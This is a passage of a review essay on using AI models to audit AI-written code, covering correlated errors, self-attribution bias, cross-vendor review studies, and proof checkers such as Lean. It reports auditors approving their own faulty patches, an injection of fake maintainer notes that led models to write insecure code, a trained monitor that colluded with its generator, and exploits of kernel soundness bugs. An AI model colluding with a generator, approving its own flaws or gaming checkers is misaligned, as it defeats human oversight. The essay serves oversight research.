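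Nogueira and colleagues calculated the overlap expected by chance by assuming that all ordinary tests were equally hard, and that all edge cases were as hard as one another. Some of the overlap they found may therefore come from the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. But they also found shared reasoning when they read roughly 650 faulty solutions. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty solutions made the same error. They relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values were laid out on it. Because these 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, counting failed tests in a case like this understates how much the authors have in common.

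### What an author and its auditor may share

Both studies compare authors with other authors, and neither has one model review another's code. Their results apply most directly to an auditor that solves the problem itself and compares answers, because an auditor that makes the same mistake as the author will accept the wrong answer. But a model that makes a mistake while writing may recognise it while reading, and a model that would have written the code correctly may miss the error in someone else's code. Only experiments with real reviewers can show how often either happens.

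Ghanem argues that the same mechanism should nevertheless link authors and auditors. A model tends to write a flawed pattern because its training makes the pattern look normal, and it will tend to approve the pattern for the same reason. He lists six things that the author and auditor may share, and judges that changing vendors addresses only some of them.

| What author and auditor may share | Likely effect | Does an auditor from another vendor avoid it? |
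|---|---|---|
| Data: overlapping training text and code | The same idea of what normal code looks like | Usually not |
| Model lineage: the same base model, or a common model that both learned from | Nearly identical errors | Partly |
| Training procedure and vendor | A preference for code like the auditor's own | Yes |
| Toolchain: the same agent program, prompts, reference documents or scanners | One bad setting or hidden instruction misleads both | No |
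| Method of checking: both rely on a trained model's opinion | Both are weak on the same kinds of flaw | No; this takes a test, an analyser or a proof |
| Basis of judgment: the same expectation or specification | An error in the specification passes every check of the code | No |

CrossAudit's rule that author and auditor must come from different vendors thus deals with the third item and part of the second, and its scripts deal with the fifth for the errors they cover. Ghanem cites a study by Norbert Tihanyi and colleagues of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models as evidence that vendor labels are not very informative. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. Two companies can have separate staff, managers and money and still license the same model, so their organizational independence may not make their failures independent.

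Since ρ describes a pair of models, an auditor may be independent of one generator and closely correlated with another. It may also be independent of a generator on memory errors but not on access-control errors. Ghanem therefore recommends measuring ρ separately for each class of fault, and again whenever either model changes.

The auditor's miss rate on the generator's own faults determines how many of them get through. The ratio ρ shows how far a developer can trust a score that the auditor earned on faults from somewhere else. A poor auditor can therefore have a low ρ. An auditor that misses 5% of planted faults and 15% of the generator's has a ρ of 3, but it is much more useful than one that misses 40% of both and has a ρ of 1. An auditor that misses 80% of planted faults can't have a ρ above 1.25, because it can't miss more than all of the generator's. It may look almost independent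 simply because it misses nearly everything.

Ghanem reports no new experiment and presents it as a hypothesis that models of common origin fail together across building, defending and testing software. He would consider part of this hypothesis refuted if ρ for an author and auditor of the same origin were statistically indistinguishable from 1 across classes of fault. That could happen for some classes, because checking is sometimes easier than writing. A model that didn't think of the year 2100 while writing the leap-year function might think of it when asked what could go wrong.

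### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more alike. This would slow progress without necessarily reversing it. If the generator's fault rate and the auditor's general miss rate both halve while ρ doubles, the escape rate falls by half. If their failures were independent, it would fall by three quarters.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If this happens on 91% of questions instead, their score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses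 the probability that each model gives to each answer. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

They also asked nine models to judge free-text answers without an answer key, which is closer to what an auditor does. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

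Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a larger set of more than 350 models. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different developers. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. This might explain part of the trend if better models miss only the trickiest questions, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

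The evidence for this trend comes mostly from multiple-choice tests, which can hide joint failure because a model may guess right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a group of models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. Writing code resembles answering without options, and all 18 models that Chen tried on 63 hard programming-contest problems failed on the same 5 (7.9%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 17.6%. Models that fail on the same problem may still make different mistakes.

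Chen also warns that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often three or more fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all tasks, and any two models' errors are statistically independent. All three could be wrong on a quarter of the tasks, on an eighth or on none. So a company with a generator and two auditors can't work out how often a fault gets past both auditors by measuring each pair separately.

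Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested current models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for five small models that anyone can download. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, against 0.20 for the small models, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. For *n* judges with an average error correlation *r*, the number of independent judges that would give equivalent evidence is about

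*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For these three judges that comes to 1.4, although they came from three different companies.

Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. One possibility is that the answer key contains mistakes. Judges that are right 92% of the time make few real errors, so even a handful of wrongly labelled pairs would make all three look wrong together. The researchers found that random labelling errors had little effect, but they tested this with the weaker judges, which make many more mistakes of their own. High accuracy alone can't explain the similarity, because on a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the three strong judges were only slightly more accurate than the small ones (71% against 65%), yet their errors were still much more correlated (0.60 against 0.29).

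Other results from 2026 point the opposite way. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' coding failures were less correlated with other models' failures. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 62 tasks. The errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker group's errors had an average correlation of 0.90.

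The studies conflict partly because they paired models differently. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar ability. Nogueira and colleagues compared their strongest models with mostly weaker ones, and noticed that the strong models avoided simple errors the others kept making. Hossain and colleagues' data fit both findings, since the correlation between a leading model and a small one averaged only 0.07. But the Claude and Gemini result doesn't fit this explanation, and neither it nor the judging experiment involved reviewing code. It is still unclear whether the best models share more of their faults in code than weaker models do.

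A weaker auditor might therefore be more independent of a strong generator, but it would also miss more errors. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they combined judges. A panel of six leading models and five small ones provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for a panel of three leading models from different companies. Yet the larger panel's majority vote was right less often, 91.5% of the time compared with 93.3%.

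## Does a new session or a different model make a better reviewer?

A developer can separate the auditor from the generator by degrees. The model that wrote the code can review it in the same conversation or in a new session without that conversation. The developer can also use another model from the same vendor or one from a different vendor. Each step leaves the auditor and generator with less in common, but it doesn't always make the auditor better at telling good code from bad.

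### In the same conversation

Suppose a coding agent finishes a patch (a change to existing code) and its user asks in the same conversation whether the patch is correct. The auditor is then the same model that wrote the patch, with the same instructions and the whole record of how it got there.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how that record affects the verdict. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate work. Either the model wrote and rated the work in one reply, or the user asked it to rate work that appeared as its earlier reply. For comparison, the user presented the same work in a new conversation. A model has *self-attribution bias* if it rates work more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it.

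The clearest figures come from GPT-5 rating patches it had written for real software problems. Each project's own tests determined which patches were correct. The ratings were evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its earlier reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. In 100 pairs of a correct and a faulty patch, it would therefore put about 11 in the wrong order when it wrote and rated in one reply, compared with about one in a new conversation. The bias raised the ratings of faulty patches more than those of correct ones.

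In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted fake maintainer notes in project files, which led models to write insecure code. They then asked each model whether to approve its own insecure patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch in the conversation where it had written it as in a new one. All ten models showed the bias on at least one task, but not on every task.

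Just telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect. In new conversations, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more didn't reliably reduce the bias.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who tests an auditor on code from elsewhere could therefore measure 0.99 and then deploy a setup that achieves 0.89. Moving the patch to a new conversation avoids the bias, but some developers may prefer asking a follow-up question in the same conversation because it is easier to build, and cheaper when the system can reuse its earlier processing.

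The bias may matter less once somebody else has found the fault. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) describes a test with models from four families. An automatic checker first confirmed that a proposed fix improved a draft. The model that had written the draft and a fresh model then each decided whether to accept the fix, and their decisions did not detectably differ. However, the drafts were answers to written instructions, not code, and accepting a good fix is easier than noticing a fault unprompted.

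### In a fresh session

When the same model audits the code in a fresh session, it doesn't receive the earlier reasoning, the false starts or any claim that the tests passed. It still has the same training and usually the same specification, so it may misread a requirement just as the generator did.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found little benefit from a fresh session alone. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song compared ten ways of reviewing these items, with 90 sessions for each, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that are correct. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that chance could easily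 explain. Asking it to check a second time in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

This comparison is a weak test of self-attribution bias. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting a new session. Claude had planted the errors after it finished writing, so the reviewer in the original conversation was not judging its own unintentional mistakes.

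In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied unintentional mistakes. Ten models wrote changes to real Python projects, and hidden tests determined which changes were correct. From each model, the researchers took 109 wrong changes and matched each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all of these changes, producing 21,800 reviews. Each review took place in a fresh session with the author's identity removed, and the reviewer could write and run tests.

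The three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong changes but only 37–52% of other models', so they missed their own faults 1.5 to 2 times as often. This resembles a coincident-failure ratio above 1, although the comparison is with other models' natural faults instead of planted ones.

But these reviewers also rejected their own correct code less often, at 14–34% compared with 45–61% for other models' correct code. The figures imply that GPT-5.6 rejected about 18% of its own wrong changes and 14% of its own correct ones, compared with about 48% and 45% for other models' changes. It rejected other models' code much more often, but was no better at distinguishing wrong changes from correct ones.

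Reviewers' own tests may explain this. Cuadron and Gupta separately had GPT-5.6 write tests from the specifications alone, and only 30% of its test suites passed the human developers' correct code. If a model misreads a detail of the specification, its tests will reject correct code but pass its own code, which follows the same misreading.

Among the other seven reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong changes and 75% of other authors'. Two more accepted their own wrong changes slightly more often than others', and four showed no clear difference. All seven accepted at least 77% of wrong changes overall, which left little room to accept their own more often. Across all ten reviewers, 53% of verdicts were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

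That is far below the 0.99 GPT-5 scored in new conversations in Khullar and colleagues' study, but the faults were different. GPT-5 had written each patch in one go, while the code's authors in Cuadron and Gupta's study could run and test their work before submitting it, which would have removed many obvious faults. A reviewer can also often guess that a patch for a hard problem is wrong, but the matched pairs removed that clue because the right and wrong changes answered the same request. An auditor at a deployment gate will mostly see code that its author has already tested, so the lower result is probably the better guide.

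### Do models recognise their own code?

*Self-preference* is the tendency to favour one's own output because of what it contains, even in a new conversation. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested the obvious explanation, that a model recognises its own work, and found that models are bad at this. Five models were shown solutions to programming problems, one at a time, and asked whether they had written them. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on their own code and on other models' code) was 49–58%, where guessing gives 50%.

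When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most of them tended to choose the longer one. GPT-5 picked correctly 82% of the time when the other solution was Grok 4 Fast's, but a rule that always picked the longer solution was right 97.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only 31.5% of the time when paired with GPT-5, because it usually chose GPT-5's longer, better-documented code.

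Barkhordar and Thapa also asked some of the models which of two solutions was better, without saying who wrote them. Only Claude Haiku clearly preferred its own. This preference disappeared after a script removed comments and type annotations and gave local variables standard names, without changing what the code did. A developer could easily run such a script before any review. It can stop an auditor from rewarding familiar style, but it doesn't help if the auditor shares the author's mistaken idea of a leap year.

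### With another model

Another model from the same vendor has separate weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but it may share a base model and much of its training with the model that wrote the code. A model from a different vendor has less in common with the code's author, but the two still overlap in public training data, and changing vendors doesn't correct a faulty specification.

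The evidence on models from the same vendor is mixed. Cuadron and Gupta's GPT reviewers were strict with code from every other author, including other GPT models, but not with their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which covers a wider range of tasks, finds that having a model from another family check the answers often helps more than using one from the same family, and that having a model check its own answers helps little. Dong's result with a same-vendor auditor for CrossAudit is inconclusive because changing the model also changed how readily the auditor blocked code.

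In Song's main result, one fresh-session review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Both arrangements used two reviews, so the number of reviews doesn't explain the difference.

The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews could still come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. One review by GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as Claude found in two. When Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a gap of 4.1 percentage points that could be due to chance. Using a different model also didn't always improve the review. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an F1 of 24–27%, no higher than Claude's 28.6% on its own work.

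The two models' findings also overlapped more than chance would predict. Together they found 85 errors, but they would have found about 96 if each had found errors independently at its own rate. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Song audited the session records before the analysis and excluded some. In one run of 30 same-conversation reviews, 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so Song couldn't confirm that a model had written them. Song also removed 14 cross-model sessions in which the call had failed or the output was unreadable. The comparison of 56.7% with 42.7% uses none of the excluded sessions. However, the remaining same-model records lack the raw model output needed to check them, and Song describes them as unverified.

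The headline figures also come from a good run. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 56.7% figure is based on the first. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pair found as little as 44.7% and the Claude pair as little as 30.0%. The mixed pair stayed ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

GPT-5.4's overall advantage came mostly from the tutorials. Only a third of the items were code, but on those Claude's fresh-session reviews had the higher F1, 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when it saw the original request and 29.8% when it didn't. A different model also makes its own mistakes. In some of their false alarms, the outside reviewers flagged real features or tools as nonexistent, perhaps because the reviewer's training data lacked them.

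*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows why such experiments need repeated runs of the same model. Two versions of Kwon's review system sent models identical prompts in the first round, but one found the planted defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. A second round of review added only two or three finds, fewer than the five-run gap between the first rounds. If the two versions had used different models, a reader could have mistaken that gap for a benefit of changing models.

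### How much do reviewers' findings overlap?

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, studied reviews of real code at one software team. The study used eight model versions from five vendors, and two to four models reviewed each of 18 items. Of the 154 issues the team confirmed, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model. A typical pair of models from different vendors had only about 37% of their combined confirmed issues in common.

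Those figures are weaker evidence for using several vendors than they seem, because Stone had no repeated reviews by the same model to compare them with. Song did, and two fresh Claude sessions shared only 52% of their correct findings. Claude shared 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running one model twice would probably have produced some of the variety that Stone attributes to different vendors.

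The list of confirmed issues came almost entirely from the models' own findings, so it leaves out defects that every model missed. A Claude model helped draft the list, and Claude models were among the reviewers. People checked the most important claims against the source code, but not every attribution.

Stone also calculates that one vendor covers 33.6% of the issues on average and two cover 57.1%. This exaggerates the gain from adding a second vendor, because part of it comes from items the first vendor's model never reviewed. The calculation counts the issues in those items as missed. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, found 47% of the issues in the items it reviewed, but the calculation puts its coverage at only 30.5%.

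The study does offer some support for fresh sessions. In several cases, a Claude Opus model reviewed code that an Opus model had written in a separate session. The reviewer missed defects that other vendors' models found, but it also found six that no other reviewer caught, including some that Stone considers the most consequential.

### When the reviewer's ability matters more

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested a popular pairing, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original draft or a corrected version.

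| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's review improved Codex's drafts, but Codex's review made Claude's drafts worse, so using a different model isn't enough to make a review helpful. A reviewer has to work out what the correct program would do, and one that can't solve the problem may replace a sound solution with its own mistake. On one problem, Codex discarded Claude's working method and wrote a new one that failed.

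A good writer also leaves a reviewer little to fix and a lot to damage. If a share *q* of drafts is correct, and the reviewer fixes a share *f* of the faulty ones and breaks a share *b* of the correct ones, review raises the number of correct programs only when

(1 − *q*)*f* > *qb*.

Claude's drafts were correct 91.4% of the time (*q* = 0.914), and the two reviewers, Claude and Codex, each fixed 30% of the faulty ones. At that rate, a reviewer had to break fewer than 2.8% of the correct drafts to fix more than it broke. Claude broke 2.8%, which cancelled out its repairs. Codex broke 12.3%, so its reviews left fewer drafts correct than before.

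These results depend partly on the rule that the reviewer had to return a program. An auditor that only reports findings can't break the code directly, although a generator that acts on a false alarm may break it. Some of the repairs were also trivial, such as a "fix" in which Claude removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading Codex's program. In both cross-model pairings, the change from the writer's own score was statistically significant, but the difference between the two pairings' final scores, 89.7% and 82.8%, was not.

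### Difference or capability?

Friedman, in *AI monocultures*, argues that the reviewer should differ from the model that wrote the code. He compares a company that uses one model to write and review code to a farm that plants a single crop, where one disease can destroy everything. He concedes that changing vendors won't automatically help if the models share training data, and says that real independence requires different data and signals. Friedman is chief executive of Qodo, which sells code review tools. Qodo, like CodeRabbit, gains if customers buy their reviewer separately.

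The argument for using a more capable reviewer is that a reviewer can only report faults it can detect. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that models that solve problems more accurately are generally more accurate at checking solutions too. Xiang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Theo Olausson and colleagues, who found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code. There are commercial interests on this side too, since Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models that write and review code. OpenAI has a stake in both arguments because it also offers a plug-in that lets Claude Code users send their work to Codex for review.

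Both could be true, and an experiment that changes the reviewer's identity and ability together can't separate them. The simplest design that can has two models review their own faults and each other's. If *m*(A, B) is the share of B's faults that A misses, the average advantage of a different reviewer is

½[*m*(A, A) + *m*(B, B) − *m*(A, B) − *m*(B, A)].

Each reviewer and each author appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If, in general, one model is better at reviewing or one author's faults are harder to find, that effect cancels out.

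This formula can be applied to Xiang and colleagues' figures if every fault that a reviewer failed to fix counts as a miss. Claude missed 70% of its own faults and 21% of Codex's, while Codex missed 36% of its own and 70% of Claude's. On average, the miss rate was about 8 points lower when a different model reviewed the draft. But Claude's average miss rate across both sets of drafts was also about 8 points lower than Codex's. Both differences arise entirely because Claude fixed five more of Codex's drafts than Codex did, so the experiment can't show whether Claude fixed them because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer.

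The same calculation shows that a different reviewer broke about 4 percentage points more of the correct drafts. This fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding that some models object more to code they didn't write, whether or not it is wrong. An experiment that reports only recall would count these extra objections as a benefit of using a different reviewer, so a fair test has to compare reviewers at the same false-positive rate.

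It would also need faults that several generators made naturally, since an error planted afterwards may not fall in the generator's blind spot. The most informative comparison would be between a second run of the same model and one run of a different model that is equally good at reviewing. If the different model adds more, then using a different model helps for reasons other than reviewing skill. A second test could compare a strong reviewer from the generator's vendor with a weaker one from another vendor.

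Judging whether two models are equally good at reviewing requires measuring their reviewing, because skill at writing code is an unreliable guide. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at both of the ten models Cuadron and Gupta tested. It completed 67% of their long coding projects, and in 19% of the matched pairs it rejected the wrong change and accepted the correct one. But GPT-6 Astra completed more projects than GPT-5.6 (53% against 45%) and judged both changes correctly in fewer pairs (9% against 13%).

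On this evidence, a developer should always start a fresh session for the review, because it takes little effort and removes a bias that can be large. The developer should then choose the reviewer, from any vendor, that has the best record of finding faults in that generator's code with a tolerable false-alarm rate. If there is money for a second review, a capable model from another vendor is a reasonable choice, but the evidence that it beats a second review by the best available model is weak.

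### Could different systems catch one that cheats?

These experiments mostly concern unintentional mistakes. The researcher K. Eric Drexler has argued that diversity also protects against AI systems that might work together to deceive people. He says that collusion is difficult and that developers can make it harder. He was responding to writers on AI risk who had assumed that sufficiently advanced systems would collude, making it pointless to use one to check another.

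To collude, each system must expect the others to cooperate, and they must agree on a plan without being detected. This is hard for systems that have different training and tasks, share no memory and can't communicate freely. It gets harder with more systems, because a single honest report can expose the plan. Developers can also reward systems for finding one another's faults. A generator that planted a flaw in its code would then have to count on every auditor staying silent.

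Suppose each of five auditors has a 50% chance of reporting a flaw. All five will fail to report it about 3% of the time if they decide independently, but 50% of the time if they are copies that always make the same decision. The argument for using several auditors therefore depends on real differences between them, and critics doubt that the leading models, which come from only a few companies, differ enough.

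Another objection is that similar systems might coordinate without exchanging messages, if each can predict what the others would do. Barkhordar and Thapa's results are mildly reassuring, because a model that can't recognise its own code will have a harder time choosing when to leave problems unreported. But they also cite an experiment in which Gardner-Challis and colleagues trained a monitoring model to recognise its generator's code. The monitor still colluded effectively after the researchers removed the comments. Recognition is weak in models without such training, but it may improve.

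Several auditors can also fail to report a problem without coordinating. Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias has much the same effect as collusion, since a model approves bad work that it produced, yet nothing suggests that the models they tested were scheming. Ruling out collusion would therefore not show that the auditors will report bad work.

Drexler's argument works only if at least one auditor can see the flaw and people can trust its report. If the generator is far more capable than its auditors, an honest auditor may not understand the code it is reviewing. Even if it does, its warning may be hard to tell from a false alarm. Cuadron and Gupta's strictest reviewers, for example, rejected correct code about as often as wrong code. The developer would need a way to check the report without asking another model.

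## Checks that do not rely on a model's judgment

An auditor's warning is easier to trust if it comes with something anyone can verify, such as an input that crashes the program. Type checkers, analysers, fuzzers and proof checkers supply such evidence. Like CrossAudit's scripts, they are not trained, so they have no training in common with the generator. Ghanem concludes that the weakness of these tools is coverage, not a lack of independence, since each detects only certain kinds of fault.

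### Reading the code and running it

A *type checker* works out what kind of value each expression produces, such as a number or a piece of text, and rejects code that uses the wrong kind. It would reject a program that passes the text "2100" to the leap-year function. It would accept the faulty function, because taking a whole number and returning true or false are the correct types for it.

A *static analyser* also examines code without running it, but follows values further. It might check whether text typed by a user can reach a database command without being cleaned. No program can answer such questions correctly for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing, so analysers approximate and raise false alarms, miss faults, or both. Ghanem adds that they do not report faults that exist only relative to somebody's intentions. For example, an analyser won't report that a clerk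 can approve his own refund unless someone has written a rule against it.

A *fuzzer*, which feeds a program many generated inputs to try to make it crash or hang, can easily miss a rare fault. If only one value of a 32-bit number triggers a fault, 100 million random inputs will find it about 2% of the time. Modern fuzzers improve on this by keeping and varying inputs that reach new parts of the code. A *memory sanitiser* adds checks to a program to report improper uses of memory as they happen. A common design surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and reports any access to it. This exposes a read one byte past the end of a block, which might otherwise go unnoticed. But a sanitiser detects only faults on the paths that run, so developers often combine sanitisers with fuzzers.

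None of these tools would flag the leap-year function's answer for 2100, because the answer has the right type and the function doesn't crash or access forbidden memory. A fuzzer could find the fault by comparing the function's answers with those of an established calendar library, which would then serve as the oracle.

Even these tools can have a coincident-failure ratio above 1. A coding agent can run the same fuzzer before submitting its work and fix the faults it finds. The remaining faults are the ones the fuzzer tends to miss, so it will detect a smaller share of them than of planted faults, even though it shares no training with the agent. A proof avoids this problem for the property it establishes, because it covers every input.

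### Proof-carrying code

In the mid-1990s George Necula, working with Peter Lee, developed a way for a computer to run a stranger's program safely without trusting the stranger. *Proof-carrying code* works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a property that programs must have, such as never reading outside the array they are given.
2. The author writes the program and adds hints, such as facts that hold each time round a loop.
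3. A tool turns the program into a mathematical statement whose truth guarantees the property.
4. The author proves the statement by any method and sends the proof with the program.
5. The recipient derives the statement again from the program that arrived, and a small checker verifies each step of the proof. The program runs only if the proof passes.

Suppose a loop reads item *i* of an array of length *n*, starting at *i* = 0, adding 1 each time and continuing while *i* < *n*. The author must prove that 0 ≤ *i* < *n* at every read. *i* is never negative because it starts at 0 and only increases, and it is less than *n* because the loop checks this before each read. If the author had mistakenly written the loop condition as *i* ≤ *n*, they could not prove that *i* < *n*, because *i* could equal *n*.

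It doesn't matter whether the author is careless, malicious or an AI model, because the recipient relies on the proof, not the author's word. If someone alters the program on the way, the recipient derives a different statement to be proved, and the old proof normally fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program has the property too. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, just as confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching.

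The recipient still has to trust the checker and the tool that derives the statement. People can read a small checker in full, and others can rewrite it from scratch, but nobody can read an AI model's billions of weights this way. Software that helps find proofs can be large and unreliable because, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the checker will reject any invalid proof it produces.

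*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a safety proof also needs less from its axioms than many proofs do. The axioms don't all have to be true, as long as they don't contradict one another. Suppose the axioms prove that a program never breaks a rule, but it breaks the rule at step 1,000. Working through those 1,000 steps would prove the violation, so the axioms would contradict one another.

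### When the checker has a bug

Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs, passes every proof to a small checker called the *kernel*. The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. The worst kind, a *soundness bug*, lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Any other statement follows from a false one, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, so with one such bug, the kernel can certify any program as safe.

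People using AI found several soundness bugs in Lean in 2026. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though an attacker could exploit it only from inside the same process as the kernel. Days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, that exploited a more serious bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that the kernel had failed to check certain parts of a type definition and that they posted a fix an hour after receiving a report.

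The false disproof had also passed a recent version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed its bug a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

In August, Lean's release notes (2026) described three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Together with Kumar's, they provide a small test of whether separately written checkers fail in the same cases.

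| Bug in Lean's official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean, a checker written in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of a type definition (July) | Didn't share it, but the false proof used another bug | Shared it |
| Wrong test of whether an expression is a proposition (August) | Shared it | Developers believe it didn't share it |
| Comparison results that depended on earlier comparisons (August) | Rejected both known false proofs | Not stated |
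| Overflow in a counter used to manage memory (August) | Unaffected | Not stated |

Nanoda shared one of the four bugs even though it was written independently. Lean4lean shared a different one because its developers had adapted the affected code from the official kernel. As with N-version programming, using separate programs reduces the risk of a shared failure but doesn't remove it, and copying code between them reduces the benefit.

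Lean's September release notes (2026) list fixes for Selsam's three bugs and several extra checks inside the kernel. All three bugs needed a deliberately constructed input, so an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger them. Such bugs matter more if a generator searches for anything the checker will accept. Lean's July release notes (2026) also announce plans to invest more in independent checkers. By late November, Lean's public test site listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same checker. Fifteen entries, including the official kernel, rejected all 97 invalid test proofs, while nine accepted at least one. A checker that passes this test resists known tricks, but it may still have a different kind of bug.

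A false proof can appear to pass without a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with the check marks that normally signal success. The security firm exploited a fault in a low-level function that cuts up text.

Lean's manual now advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and to check them with a tool called *comparator*. A trusted person first writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. It confirms that the statement and its definitions haven't changed, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and, in its strictest mode, that several separate kernels accept the proof. Kumar's bug could get past comparator, although a current version of nanoda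 would have caught it. The strictest mode still depends on the sandbox working, the kernels not all sharing a bug, and the statement in the trusted file being correct.

### Proofs that establish too little

A correct proof can certify a useless program. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the result be in order. This Lean code meets it:

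```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

Suppose a sorting function discards its input and returns an empty list, and a theorem states that no item in the result is larger than a later one. The theorem is true because the result has no items. Every proof-checking kernel should accept the proof, so using more kernels would not reveal the problem. The specification also has to require that the result contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, a function could satisfy the specification and be too slow to use, because the specification doesn't limit running time.

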